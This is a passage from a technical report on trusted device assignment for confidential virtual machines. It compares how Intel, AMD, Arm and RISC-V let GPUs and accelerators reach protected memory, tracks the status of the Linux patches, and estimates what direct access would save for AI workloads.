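1. The hypervisor asks the TDX Module to block the page. The TDX Module records the current "epoch", a counter that shows when this happened.
2. The hypervisor starts a new epoch. The TDX Module records that two IOMMUs are attached to the guest.
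3. The hypervisor requests an invalidation for each IOMMU, and the TDX Module puts both requests in its trusted queues.
4. When the hardware has finished, the hypervisor asks the TDX Module to check the queues. The count drops from two to one, then to zero.
5. The TDX Module lets the hypervisor remove the page only after both IOMMUs and the processor cores have discarded their old translations.

The hypervisor still does most of the scheduling, but it gains nothing by skipping a step, because the page stays with the guest. The same rule applies when the hypervisor removes a device's access. It must block the device's entry, complete the invalidation and only then delete the entry.

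The guest must also confirm with the TDX Module that the GPU is unbound before reusing the GPU's buffers. Otherwise, it could put new secrets in memory that the GPU can still reach.

When a guest is divided into smaller virtual machines, the main one manages the others' access and needs to request its own IOMMU invalidations. The TDX Module accepts these requests, passes the work to the hypervisor, and reports completion only after every affected IOMMU has finished.

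The host pauses all confidential VMs while it updates the TDX Module, but their devices may stay in the Run state and continue to read and write private memory through DMA. The IOMMU must therefore keep enforcing the old tables while the host replaces the software that manages them. A GPU could finish a long calculation during the pause, and the results would be in memory when the guest resumed.

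### Arm CCA device assignment

Arm's extension for trusted devices, RME-DA, lets a device's requests enter the Realm world. Because the granule table doesn't record which confidential VM owns a page, the SMMU's second-stage page tables have to keep one VM's GPU out of another VM's memory.

*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best academic account of how this works. Each request reaches the SMMU with two bits that mark its world. The SMMU uses the device's stream ID, which corresponds to the requester ID, to find an entry in a stream table. That entry points to the device's second-stage table. After translation, the granule protection check confirms that a request from that world may access the page.

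The SMMU doesn't check whether the two bits are correct. The device or the root port must set them, and Arm leaves the method to the chip's designer. If a chip marked an ordinary network card's requests as Realm requests, the granule check would no longer stop them.

The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the trusted software that isolates confidential VMs from each other, can directly manage the SMMU's entries for Realm devices. Its role is similar to that of Intel's TDX Module. The Root firmware still controls the granule table.

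### ACAI: admitting accelerators with Arm's protection tables

ACAI is a research system that gives confidential VMs on Arm access to GPUs and other accelerators. Its design changed between versions. In 2023, Arm's specification didn't allow external PCI Express devices into the Realm world, so Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2023) proposed using two granule tables in *ACAI*. The processor's table marked a shared buffer as Realm memory to block the hypervisor, while the table for devices marked it as Normal memory so that the accelerator could access it.

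That arrangement alone would have let every device use the buffer, so the SMMU's page tables also had to limit access to one accelerator. The 2024 version uses RME-DA to put the buffer directly in the Realm world and keeps the two tables only as a workaround in its simulator.

ACAI enforces five rules:

- Each accelerator has an identity that another device can't forge.
- Only one confidential VM owns the accelerator and can configure it.
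- The owner and the accelerator have the same mapping from guest pages to host pages.
- No two guest pages lead to the same host page.
- No two accelerators can reach the same protected host page.

To prepare a DMA transfer, the guest gives the RMM a list of buffers. The RMM checks that the guest owns the pages and that no other accelerator has them. The Root firmware then adds the pages to the SMMU's table. This limits the accelerator to the buffers the guest has listed, but the guest has to make extra calls when it sets up transfers.

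ACAI has the Root firmware control the SMMU, whereas RME-DA would let the RMM manage Realm devices. Sridhara and colleagues argue that some SMMU settings affect the whole machine, and that race conditions could arise if the hypervisor and the RMM changed them at the same time. The hypervisor must send its SMMU changes to the firmware, which allows only settings on a safe list and blocks features such as Address Translation Services. The drawback is that this adds code at the machine's highest privilege level. ACAI's changes came to 1,588 lines in the Root firmware, 382 in the RMM and 1,734 in the guest's kernel.

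ACAI also makes device assignment less flexible, because a confidential VM gets its accelerator at creation and keeps it until the VM is destroyed. Sridhara and colleagues consider this acceptable, since cloud providers often sell a VM and its GPU together.

### What ACAI measured

Because no processor with Arm CCA was available, the researchers ran the trusted software on Arm's public simulator. The simulator can't connect to real PCI Express cards, so they built a bridge to an Intel machine with an old GeForce GTX 460 SE graphics card and a Xilinx FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. They tested nine standard programs on the GPU and four small matrix programs on the FPGA.

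The simulator counts instructions accurately but doesn't predict how long they take. All the percentages below are therefore changes in the number of processor instructions:

| Comparison | GPU | FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| ACAI against a system with no protection | 43.5% more | 12.1% more |
| Effect of ACAI's changes on ordinary virtual machines | 3.8% more | 1.9% more |

The 43.5% figure includes the overhead of the confidential VM itself. It appears to exclude one-time setup, since the published figures for computation and data transfer alone average about 43%. Including setup roughly triples the instruction count for the smallest GPU program, which moves only 0.5 MB. Setup would matter much less for a language model that runs for days.

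Much of the remaining overhead came from calls to trusted software. On GPU programs, ACAI roughly doubled the number of switches between privilege levels compared with a confidential VM without ACAI. The guest needed more calls to protect a buffer when the hypervisor had scattered it across memory.

An optimised version maps all the guest's memory for the accelerator in advance, which avoids a call for each transfer. It was 26% faster than the basic version on the GPU and 3.1% faster on the FPGA, again judged by instruction count. However, the guest takes longer to create, and the accelerator can reach all of its memory, as in Intel's design.

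The researchers also compared ACAI with encrypted bounce buffers, which needed 26.8 times as many instructions on the GPU with all encryption done in software. When they estimated the cost using a real Arm processor's encryption instructions, the ratio fell to between 16 and 19 for the nine programs. The paper describes this as two orders of magnitude, which its figures don't support.

Even the lower ratio is weak evidence about AI workloads, because it compares only the estimated overhead of moving data and excludes the GPU's computation. The largest GPU program also moved only 71 MB, about one two-thousandth of the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example.

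### What ACAI assumes about the link

ACAI uses IDE to authenticate an accelerator's requests as well as to keep them secret. The Root firmware gives the root port a separate key for each accelerator and ties that key to the accelerator's requester ID, so the root port discards packets with a forged ID. The root port can then rely on the T bit in a valid packet and mark the request as belonging to the Realm world.

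This works only if the hypervisor can't read or replace the keys, and if the root port sets the world bits correctly. The accelerator must also support attestation and protect data in its own memory. The 2023 version relied partly on Access Control Services to check requester IDs, which gives weaker protection against someone who can tamper with the link.

The prototype tested none of these assumptions. Its hardware used an older generation of PCI Express without IDE, and the simulator couldn't model device attestation, key setup or memory encryption. The overhead figures therefore support the claim that the SMMU and its trusted software can manage accelerators with a moderate increase in instructions. They don't show how secure or fast a complete system would be.

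### RISC-V CoVE-IO

CoVE is RISC-V's architecture for confidential VMs, and CoVE-IO extends it to TDISP devices. The host security manager is trusted software that runs above more privileged firmware. The hypervisor asks the manager to bind a device and map its registers, and the guest decides whether to accept the device. In the running example, the manager would control the IOMMU's record for 01:00.1 and the second-stage table used for the device's private DMA.

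CoVE-IO mainly defines the calls between the guest, the hypervisor and the trusted software. It gives chip designers more freedom in the hardware than SEV-TIO or TDX Connect, which each describe one company's processors. Two RISC-V servers could therefore support the same calls but protect memory in different ways.

Sridhara and colleagues expect that ACAI's rules could also work on RISC-V, with IOPMP checking the device's requests. They note that scalability and attestation would need more work. Scalability is a concern because the IOPMP version described earlier supports only 64 source IDs.

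### The four designs compared

| | AMD SEV-TIO | Intel TDX Connect | Arm CCA with RME-DA | RISC-V CoVE-IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted component | AMD Secure Processor | TDX Module | RMM and Root firmware | Host security manager and privileged firmware |
| What grants access | Secure Device Table entry and RMP | Trusted IOMMU tables and Secure EPT | SMMU stream and second-stage tables, plus the granule table | IOMMU tables under trusted control |
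| Who can revoke access | The hypervisor can unbind the device; the guest can remove pages | The hypervisor can unbind the device; the guest can request it | Trusted software; in ACAI, only when the VM is destroyed | Trusted software, at the hypervisor's request |
| Host code the guest must trust | Secure Processor firmware | TDX Module | RMM and Root firmware | Host security manager and privileged firmware |
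| Hardware availability | Firmware interface published as a technical preview in July 2025 | Announced for Xeon 6 | Not available for ACAI's tests in 2024 | A specification, not a product |

AMD's approach lets the hypervisor keep its usual page tables, but the IOMMU has to check page ownership as part of each new translation. Intel avoids that check by having the TDX Module control the page table, but the module then has to track every mapping and invalidation that affects a trusted device. The published specifications don't include timings, so they can't show which approach is faster.

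Hardware may be announced before customers can use the whole path. Intel promotes TDX Connect as a fast, encrypted connection between the processor and GPU. But Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0* (2026), which covers the calls a guest needs to bind a device, was still a draft in February 2026 and did not commit Intel to a product. AMD's support is also arriving in parts. The first phase of Kardashevskiy's Linux code turns on SEV-TIO if the processor supports it, then sets up SPDM and IDE. A later proposed patch in *coco/sev-guest* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lets a guest configure its secure table entry and accept a device.

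## What operating systems and drivers must change

Even if a server's processor and GPU both support TDISP, the guest's kernel may still copy every prompt into a bounce buffer. Linux in a confidential VM treats private memory as unreachable by any device. When a driver requests a DMA buffer, the kernel either gives it shared memory or copies the data through SWIOTLB, its generic bounce buffer. To use direct access, the kernel must instead determine whether each device can reach private memory, so it needs a record of which devices the guest has accepted.

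The guest must also map an accepted GPU's protected registers as private, because the GPU rejects any request to them that lacks the T bit.

### Linux's four phases

Developers working on AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V support are building a common Linux framework called PCI/TSM. Kardashevskiy, who writes AMD's part, lists its four phases:

1. **Link encryption.** The host asks its security manager to authenticate the device and set up IDE. The guest takes no part.
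2. **Lock and accept.** The host and guest take the interface through the TDISP states, and the guest reads the interface report.
3. **Private MMIO and DMA.** The host's virtualisation code learns to map private registers and to set up trusted DMA.
4. **Attestation.** The guest gets the device's certificates and measurements.

Developers plan to add the code in this order. A guest should check a GPU's certificates before accepting it, but the standard way to get them will be added last. A kernel with only the first three phases could give a card access to private memory even though the guest had no standard way to verify the card's manufacturer.

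In the first phase, the host security manager runs SPDM and installs the keys, rather than a Linux driver. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) explains that a confidential VM will later need that manager to attest to the device, and it can't rely on keys that the untrusted host installed. Also, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to put keys in the root port. Link encryption has some value even without confidential VMs, because it authenticates the card and may stop a tap from recording plaintext.

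### Locking and accepting a device in the guest

In the proposed Linux code, an administrator or a startup script controls the process through small files that the kernel creates for each TDISP device. For the GPU in the running example, the steps would be:

1. Detach any driver that is already using 01:00.1.
2. Write the security manager's name to the device's "lock" file, which freezes the configuration.
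3. Check the evidence.
4. Write 1 to the "accept" file, which moves the interface to Run.
5. Load the driver again. The kernel now gives it private memory for DMA and maps the registers listed in the interface report as private.

Three of Kardashevskiy's nine patches from February 2026 remove the old defaults for accepted devices. With these patches, Linux no longer forces the devices' transfers through SWIOTLB, requires their buffers to be shared, or changes the encryption state of the pages they use. Another patch avoids unnecessary writes to a device's command register, which holds basic configuration settings, probably because a configuration write can put a locked interface into the Error state.

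Arm's version does more checking inside the kernel. *coco/TSM* (K.V, 2026) has the guest fetch the certificates, measurements and interface report from the host, which keeps copies. The guest hashes each item and compares the result with a hash from the Realm Management Monitor. It also checks where the registers appear in its address space, and turns on DMA only after these checks pass. The guest still needs a policy on which manufacturers and firmware versions to trust.

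Many device drivers could keep their DMA code unchanged because they would still request buffers through the same kernel functions. NVIDIA's driver is an exception because its GPU traffic doesn't go through SWIOTLB, so changing SWIOTLB's defaults wouldn't give the GPU direct access. NVIDIA has to add a second data path to the driver.

### The host's part: KVM, VFIO and IOMMUFD

The host can't read the guest's data, but it still has to set up the device. Three parts of Linux share this work. KVM is the kernel's hypervisor, VFIO hands devices to virtual machines, and IOMMUFD lets programs manage the IOMMU's tables. They work with QEMU, an ordinary program that provides the rest of the virtual machine's hardware.

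Xu, in *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*, posted 30 draft patches for this in May 2025. They address three problems.

The first is mapping private registers. KVM usually finds a device's registers through QEMU's mapping of them, but QEMU is part of the untrusted host and shouldn't be able to access private registers. The patches instead use DMABUF, Linux's mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers, to pass the register region from VFIO to KVM.

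The next group of patches adds code to forward requests from the guest. When the guest sends a request to bind 01:00.1, KVM passes the call to QEMU, which decodes it and calls new functions in VFIO and IOMMUFD. Those functions then send the bind request to the host security manager.

The last group handles removal. The TDX Module requires the host to follow a fixed order when unbinding a device, whether the guest returns the device to shared use, someone unplugs the card, or the virtual machine shuts down. For example, VFIO must unbind the interface before it removes the register mappings. Xu called this part of the code "awkward" and asked for help.

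Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, replied that the series was too big to make progress even as a draft. He suggested treating the register mapping as a separate topic, building the binding code on Williams's framework, and adding the TDX code last. Xu agreed. The code, together with patches that Intel had not published, had passed an engineering test of trusted DMA in a TDX guest. This is evidence that the path can work, though Xu gave no performance figures.

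### What Linux includes so far

In December 2025, Williams asked Linus Torvalds to merge the common framework and AMD's link encryption into Linux 6.19. The request's code for binding devices was only a skeleton. AMD, Intel and Arm each had an implementation by then, but Intel's and Arm's had to wait for other changes.

Intel's support for link encryption followed in a 31-patch series in March 2026. Xu aimed it at Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". Thirteen of the patches prepare Linux to use extensions to the TDX Module, which need extra memory from the host. The extensions let the host interrupt the module during SPDM and IDE setup, which can take a long time, and resume it later. The series builds on a test release of Linux 7.0 and edits files that Williams's request had created, so the framework and AMD's part were in the main kernel by then.

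| Phase | AMD | Intel | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | In the main kernel, requested for 6.19 | Patches, March 2026 | Implementation existed in December 2025 but was not in the 6.19 request |
| Lock and accept | Guest patches, February 2026; host code in AMD's public repository | Draft host patches, May 2025 | Draft guest patches, April 2026 |
| Private MMIO and DMA | Guest changes in the same patches | Draft host patches, May 2025 | Guest changes in the same drafts |
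| Attestation | Planned | Planned | Evidence checks in the same drafts |

Only AMD's link encryption is confirmed in a released kernel. The other entries describe code that was still under review on the dates shown, and maintainers may have merged some of it later in 2026. An operator therefore has to check both the host and guest kernel versions, because direct access needs support in each.

A cloud provider could also ship its own kernel with unmerged patches, so support in mainline Linux is a good guide to what most customers can install themselves but a weaker one to what a large provider runs.

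### One device, two kinds of memory

An accepted GPU may still need to read shared memory. Suppose a 140-gigabyte encrypted file of model weights arrives through a network card that the guest hasn't accepted. The card can write only to shared memory. If the GPU can read the file there, it can fetch the weights and decrypt them itself. Otherwise the guest's processor must first copy the whole file into private memory.

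In a discussion with Kardashevskiy (2026, *dma/swiotlb*), Gunthorpe wants shared buffers to work with every PCI device, whether or not it uses TDISP. The February patches didn't provide for this, because they let an accepted device use private memory but gave the kernel no way to direct a particular transfer to shared memory.

Gunthorpe suggested using vTOM (virtual top of memory), an AMD feature that divides a guest's addresses at a boundary. The hardware treats addresses below the boundary as private and those above it as shared. With an invented boundary at 0x400000000000, the two cases would look like this:

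| Buffer | Address the driver gives the GPU | How the IOMMU treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt, in private memory | 0x000012345A40 | Private |
| The encrypted weights, in shared memory | 0x400012400000 | Shared |

The two addresses differ in one high bit, which selects private or shared memory. The driver would mark the buffer as shared when requesting a DMA address, and the kernel would return the address with this bit already set. Gunthorpe also proposed an alternative in which the guest's first-stage IOMMU table marks each page as private or shared, using the same encryption bit as the processor's page tables.

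Kardashevskiy first asked for a real example of why this was needed. In early April 2026 he reported that a test version of the kernel could use vTOM to send an accepted device's DMA to either kind of memory, "with some little hacks". On April 15 he was still asking for a reply.

Arm's draft is stricter about SWIOTLB, which it treats as a pool of shared memory and bars accepted devices from using. This prevents the kernel from silently copying an accepted GPU's private data into a buffer the host can read.

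AMD's approach is more useful for AI workloads that receive encrypted data from untrusted cards, but it depends on each driver labelling its buffers correctly. If a driver mistakenly labelled a results buffer as shared, the GPU would write the model's answer there in plaintext, and neither the GPU nor the IOMMU would report an error.

### Drivers that trust their devices

Direct access also exposes the weakness that Reshetova and Bilbao pointed out, which is that most drivers were written for trusted hardware. Lefeuvre, Chisnall and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards (Really) Safe and Fast Confidential I/O* that neither the interfaces nor the drivers were designed for mutual distrust, which is hard to add later. They think the problem is worse for confidential VMs than for enclaves, because vendors promote confidential VMs as a way to run existing software, including old drivers.

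Such a driver can fail through a "double fetch." Suppose a device puts a 64-byte reply in shared memory and writes the length beside it. The driver reads the length, confirms that 64 bytes will fit in its private buffer, then reads the length again when it copies the data. If the host changes the value to 6,400 between the two reads, the driver writes far past the end of the buffer. Copying the length into private memory once, then using only that copy, prevents the attack.

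Lefeuvre and colleagues classified the security changes made to two sets of Linux drivers for hypervisor-provided virtual devices, VirtIO and NetVSC, to find out how well programmers fix such problems. Of about 40 changes to VirtIO, 12 reverted or corrected earlier security changes, and some of the reverted changes were never restored. About 14% of the NetVSC changes were also corrections.

The researchers blame much of this on compatibility. A stricter check can break an older device that doesn't follow the rules exactly, and maintainers then remove the check. VirtIO also supports two formats for its data queues, and each needs its own protections. SWIOTLB also reduces performance because it copies everything, even where a double fetch is impossible.

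Their evidence comes from drivers for virtual devices, mostly network ones, and has little direct bearing on GPUs. A GPU driver is much larger, and they accept that rewriting one may be impossible. In that case, they suggest isolating the driver in its own compartment inside the confidential VM, so that a device that takes over the driver doesn't automatically control the application.

### Three ways to reduce the risk

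The simplest change is to load fewer drivers. A guest can keep a list of the devices it expects and ignore any others the hypervisor presents, so an attacker can't exploit a flaw in, for example, an old sound-card driver. The guest can also use the lock and accept steps by refusing to load a GPU's driver until it has accepted the GPU. Filtering doesn't protect the drivers the guest needs, or the kernel code that discovers devices, which has to read information from the hypervisor before any driver loads.

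Programmers can also harden the remaining drivers. *CVM-Store* includes a storage driver that treats the drive as hostile. It keeps sensitive data structures out of shared memory and checks that each completion message from the drive is valid and that every value is within bounds. It also overlaps encryption with the drive's DMA transfers. On a single processor core, the complete system lost about 1% of the drive's raw write bandwidth and 1–19% of its read bandwidth for large objects.

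This is a good answer to the claim that hardening must be slow, at least for storage. Designing the encryption and data transfers together avoided the redundant copies that Lefeuvre and colleagues found in older drivers. But a storage driver has a fairly small set of commands, so the result may not apply to a GPU driver.

The third approach is to accept a device only after attestation. Lefeuvre and colleagues say that the driver doesn't need hardening once a confidential VM has attested the device and encrypted the link. But they also note that an attacker can still compromise an attested device and that devices are becoming more complex.

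The qualification matters a lot for GPUs, because GPUBreach attacked through a genuine GPU that the driver trusted. Attestation keeps the hypervisor from substituting its own device, which removes the easiest attack. A driver for an accepted GPU should still check lengths and addresses, especially since unprotected registers and interrupts remain open to the host.

### NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA documents TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers on Blackwell in a confidential VM with up to eight GPUs. Using them requires a compatible processor and "supported firmware and driver releases", according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

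The August 2025 white paper is inconsistent about whether customers can use direct access yet. It presents direct access as an existing option when describing the GPU modes, but later says that B100 and B200 GPUs can use it "in the future". It doesn't name the required firmware or driver versions.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that ordinary installations still used the older method. Asad and Grunseid's trace of the driver shows software encryption, which direct access would make unnecessary. *CVM-Store*, from October 2026, also supports this by noting TDISP's limited availability. Blackwell has the hardware and a documented mode, but none of the Blackwell benchmarks described earlier shows a released driver using that mode.

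### Google's TPU 8tx

Google's TPU 8tx, a Tensor Processing Unit (Google's own AI accelerator), is the clearest sign of a commercial system. Google announced it on November 9, 2026, in Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. AMD says its fifth-generation EPYC processors now run the host machines (Gibson, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, 2026). AMD and Google call the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

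AMD describes a process much like the one in the previous sections. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the processor's confidential-computing features check each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU computes. Google claims almost no loss of performance.

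Neither Gibson's nor TechRadar's account mentions TDISP or SEV-TIO. The system may use both, but Google designs the TPU and controls the software on the host, so it could also use a private protocol. TechRadar reports that important security details remain unpublished. The two accounts leave several questions open:

- which protocol authenticates the TPU and locks its configuration
- how a customer gets the TPU's evidence and the reference values to check it against
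- whether "in transit" includes the network between TPUs
- which workloads Google used to measure the performance loss

Availability is also unclear. TechRadar found that, according to Google's documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to its Confidential VMs. The documentation may have been out of date, or Google may offer the 8tx through a separate service. Google also plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centres. The missing details matter more there, because a model's owner would depend on attestation to know what hardware holds the weights.

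Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server processors and concentrate on TDX, adding features that include trusted device access. That leaves TDX as Intel's only way to give confidential workloads direct device access.

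## What direct access saves and what it adds

On November 18, 2026, Microsoft demonstrated a network device that uses TDISP to exchange data with a confidential VM without a bounce buffer. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reports a bandwidth of up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. The device is part of Azure Boost, Microsoft's hardware for offloading work from cloud servers, and relies on features of Intel's 6th Gen Xeon processors.

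The announced 50 gigabytes per second appears to be the only published speed for TDISP on real hardware. The announcement omits latency, processor use and packet size. It also gives no speed for the same device with a bounce buffer, so it doesn't show how much TDISP helped. Still, the speed is close to the 51.6 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for unprotected copies to a GPU, so link encryption doesn't have to slow traffic to bounce-buffer speeds.

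No comparable measurement seems to exist for a GPU. AMD says only that direct access can improve performance, and the B200 mode that NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list as generally available still uses a bounce buffer.

The figures below for direct GPU access are therefore calculated from measurements of bounce buffers and unprotected machines, on the assumption that direct access would be as fast as unprotected access apart from the overhead of IDE.

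### Which delays would disappear

| Source of delay | Unprotected | Confidential, with bounce buffers | Likely effect of direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large copies to a B200 | 51.6 GB/s | About 10 GB/s | Removes the extra copy and the software encryption |
| A 32-byte copy from a B300 | 17 µs | 40 µs | Removes the staging, so the copy could run in the background again |
| Submitting one command to a B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Uncertain |
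| Traffic between B200 GPUs | Full bandwidth | 10–18% less | None |

The rates for large copies and the figures for commands and GPU links come from Asad and Grunseid. Yin and Wang timed the 32-byte copies.

Direct access would also free processor time. At full speed, the encryption library uses about 77% of one core per GPU, so a server loading eight GPUs at once would save roughly six cores. The saving is much smaller while a model generates text, because encryption then takes about 0.5% of a core's time.

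Faster encryption instructions wouldn't achieve the same thing as direct access. When Yin and Wang turned off the processor's AES instructions, the combined transfer rate in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. But turning off only the newer, wider versions reduced the rate by just 3.4%. Much of the remaining limit must therefore come from staging and the limited number of secure copy channels.

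The time saved per small copy is harder to estimate. Yin and Wang inferred a fixed setup time of about 330 microseconds from timings inside the guest. That can't apply to every copy, since their own 32-byte copies took 40 microseconds in total. The 330-microsecond figure may apply only to copies that also allocate new memory.

The largest uncertainty is how much time direct access would save on commands. A GPU that can read private memory could fetch its commands directly, as an unprotected GPU does. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test with eight simultaneous requests, removing the entire command delay would raise throughput by half. But Verma and Drean found that most of the extra launch time on Blackwell came from setup before the encryption. If NVIDIA's firmware still did that setup, direct access might save little.

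TDISP and IDE don't change NVLink, so encrypted traffic between GPUs would be as slow as before, and the NVLink switches still couldn't add up results from several GPUs. If communication between GPUs causes all of the training slowdown, as Asad and Grunseid believe, direct access wouldn't reduce it. Verma and Drean think that launches and transfers to the processor also slow training, so they would expect some improvement.

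### The largest possible speed-up

A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, limits what faster transfers can achieve:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of each step that the GPU spends waiting for PCI Express transfers, and s is how many times faster those transfers become. Raising the transfer rate from 10 to 51.6 gigabytes per second gives s = 5.16. The last column shows the limit if transfers took no time.

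| Share of step spent waiting for transfers | Speed-up at 51.6 GB/s | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 5% | 1.04 times | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.19 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.68 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.64 times | 10 times |

Making a copy faster shortens a step only by reducing the time the GPU spends waiting for it. If a copy takes 20% of a step but the GPU computes throughout, a faster copy saves no time.

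### Why text generation gains little

Once the weights are in GPU memory, very little data crosses the link during text generation. With 128 simultaneous requests, the new tokens from one step take up about 512 bytes. Transferring them at 10 gigabytes per second takes 0.05 microseconds, in a step that lasts about 27 milliseconds.

Patched software no longer has to wait for that copy. Under varying load, Asad and Grunseid's patched single-GPU server lost at most 0.6% of its throughput to all overhead combined, so direct access couldn't recover more than that.

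Some servers have more to gain. Yin and Wang wrote a similar patch for vLLM, about 30 lines long, and tested it on a B300 with up to 512 simultaneous requests:

| Configuration | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Confidential, default scheduling | 5,026 |
| Confidential, with the patch | 5,518 |
| Unprotected, default scheduling | 6,020 |

Direct access could raise the patched server's throughput by up to 9%. Yin and Wang attribute the remaining gap to copies that still can't overlap inside the GPU, and they name TDISP as one possible remedy. They ran only one series of this test and lost access to the machine before they could repeat it, so the exact figure is uncertain.

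Speculative decoding may also benefit. In this method, the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, which requires more exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU, to as much as 70%. But some of that overhead comes from commands, so direct access might not remove all of it.

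### Loading 70 gigabytes of weights

Storing the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example at one byte per weight takes 70 gigabytes. If the weights are already in the guest's memory, copying them to the GPU takes:

- 70 ÷ 10 = 7.0 seconds through a bounce buffer
- 70 ÷ 51.6 = 1.4 seconds with direct access

Direct access saves 5.6 seconds per load. This matters little to a server that runs for weeks, but much more to a service that often switches models or starts extra servers when demand rises.

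Storage may be slower than either route to the GPU. *CVM-Store* measured reads from an encrypted drive in a confidential VM at 4.1 gigabytes per second with Linux's standard disk encryption. Reading 70 gigabytes at that rate takes 17 seconds. If the software copies each piece to the GPU while it reads the next, the whole load takes about that long with or without direct access. If it reads the whole file first, direct access reduces the total from 24 to 18 seconds.

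With faster storage, the bounce buffer would become the slowest part. The system in *CVM-Store* reads large objects at up to 13.3 GiB per second, which would deliver the file in 4.9 seconds.

The loading software can matter more than either. Yin and Wang's improved loader saved more than four minutes on a model of similar size while still using bounce buffers. An operator with a slow loader should therefore fix it before buying hardware for direct access.

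### Moving the key-value cache

Direct access would help most when the serving software keeps old conversations in main memory. The 3.3-gigabyte cache for 10,000 tokens would return to the GPU in 0.06 seconds instead of 0.33. For a 100,000-token conversation, the time would fall from 3.3 seconds to 0.6, a difference a user would notice.

These calculations may overstate the benefit. In Yin and Wang's test with a 1.1 GiB cache, confidential mode should have added about 84 milliseconds at the measured copy rates. After they changed vLLM's scheduling, the wait for the first token was only 8 milliseconds longer than on the unprotected server. Some of the copying may have overlapped with other work, or vLLM may have restored only part of the cache.

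Software can also avoid unnecessary copies. By default, vLLM moved far more data to main memory than it brought back. When Yin and Wang made it save only blocks that had appeared at least twice, the data moved out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On a confidential RTX Pro 6000, the wait for the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. Direct access would still help with caches that users come back to.

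### What IDE adds to each packet

IDE uses some of the link's bandwidth. Under the PCI Express 5.0 format, each protected packet carries an extra 4-byte prefix, and the 96-bit authentication code takes another 12 bytes. Up to eight packets can share one code, which reduces the average addition from 16 bytes per packet to as little as 4 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes.

An ordinary write with a 64-bit address already has a 16-byte header and 8 bytes of framing and error checking. The table shows how much IDE increases the total number of bytes on the link:

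| Data in the packet | Packet size without IDE | Increase with one code per packet | Increase with one code per eight packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 88 bytes | 18.2% | 6.3% |
| 256 bytes | 280 bytes | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 4,096 bytes | 4,120 bytes | 0.4% | 0.1% |

If a link is full and its packets carry 256 bytes each, IDE reduces its throughput from 51.6 gigabytes per second to about 48.8, or to 50.6 if packets share authentication codes. Loading the 70 gigabytes of weights would still take 1.4 seconds. IDE uses a larger share of the bandwidth when packets are small, but a server that sends only a few tokens per step has plenty of bandwidth to spare.

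When packets share an authentication code, the receiver can't verify the first packet until the last one arrives, which can add a short delay. A full-width PCI Express 5.0 link carries about 63 gigabytes per second in each direction. Eight packets carrying 256 bytes each total 2,284 bytes with their headers and IDE fields, and take about 36 nanoseconds to send. The encryption circuits also add some delay, but there seem to be no published measurements of it for GPUs. Even a few hundred nanoseconds would be small compared with the 12 microseconds that confidential mode now adds to each command.

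### Address translation and ownership checks

One advantage of bounce buffers is that the driver keeps reusing the same small region of memory, so its translations tend to stay in the IOTLB. Direct access causes more misses because the GPU reads weights and caches from all over the guest's memory.

The time spent on address translation depends heavily on page size. Seventy gigabytes fill about 17 million pages of 4 KiB, or 33,000 pages of 2 MiB. Suppose each page causes one miss, each miss takes one microsecond, and the IOMMU handles them one at a time. Translation would then add 17 seconds with the small pages and 0.03 seconds with the large ones. Real IOMMUs can work on several misses at once, so 17 seconds is pessimistic, but small pages could still cancel much of the benefit of direct access.

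The guest and the host both need to preserve large pages. When a guest converts a 4 KiB page from private to shared, the host may have to split a 2 MiB mapping into 512 small ones. Guests can avoid much of this splitting by keeping their shared buffers in one region.

AMD's ownership check adds another lookup, which Intel's design doesn't need. If each lookup took 0.1 microseconds and the IOMMU needed one per 2 MiB page, the 70-gigabyte load would take an extra 3 milliseconds.

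Drivers that remove mappings after every transfer also incur overhead from invalidations. A GPU driver can avoid most invalidations by keeping its buffers mapped.

### Memory the host cannot take back

With direct access, the host must pin all the private memory that the GPU might use, which in Intel's design means all of the guest's private memory. Only the shared region has to stay in place when the GPU uses a bounce buffer.

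Pinning limits overcommitment, where a host assigns its guests more memory than it has because they rarely use it all at once. A host with 2,048 gigabytes could assign 256 gigabytes to each of ten guests if each normally used half of that. If the host must pin all guest memory, it can hold at most eight of these guests, and fewer once it reserves memory for itself.

For AI servers, the practical loss from pinning is probably smaller. Linux hosts already don't swap confidential VMs' private memory to disk, and a guest with eight GPUs tends to occupy a whole server. Pinning matters more when many small guests share a machine, each with a slice of a GPU.

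Live migration is a bigger problem. A hypervisor normally copies a virtual machine's memory to another server while the machine runs, then recopies whatever changed. A GPU can change memory without involving the processor, so the IOMMU would have to record those changes. The GPU's own memory must move too. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, which takes at least 18 seconds to copy out through a bounce buffer and about 3.5 seconds with direct access.

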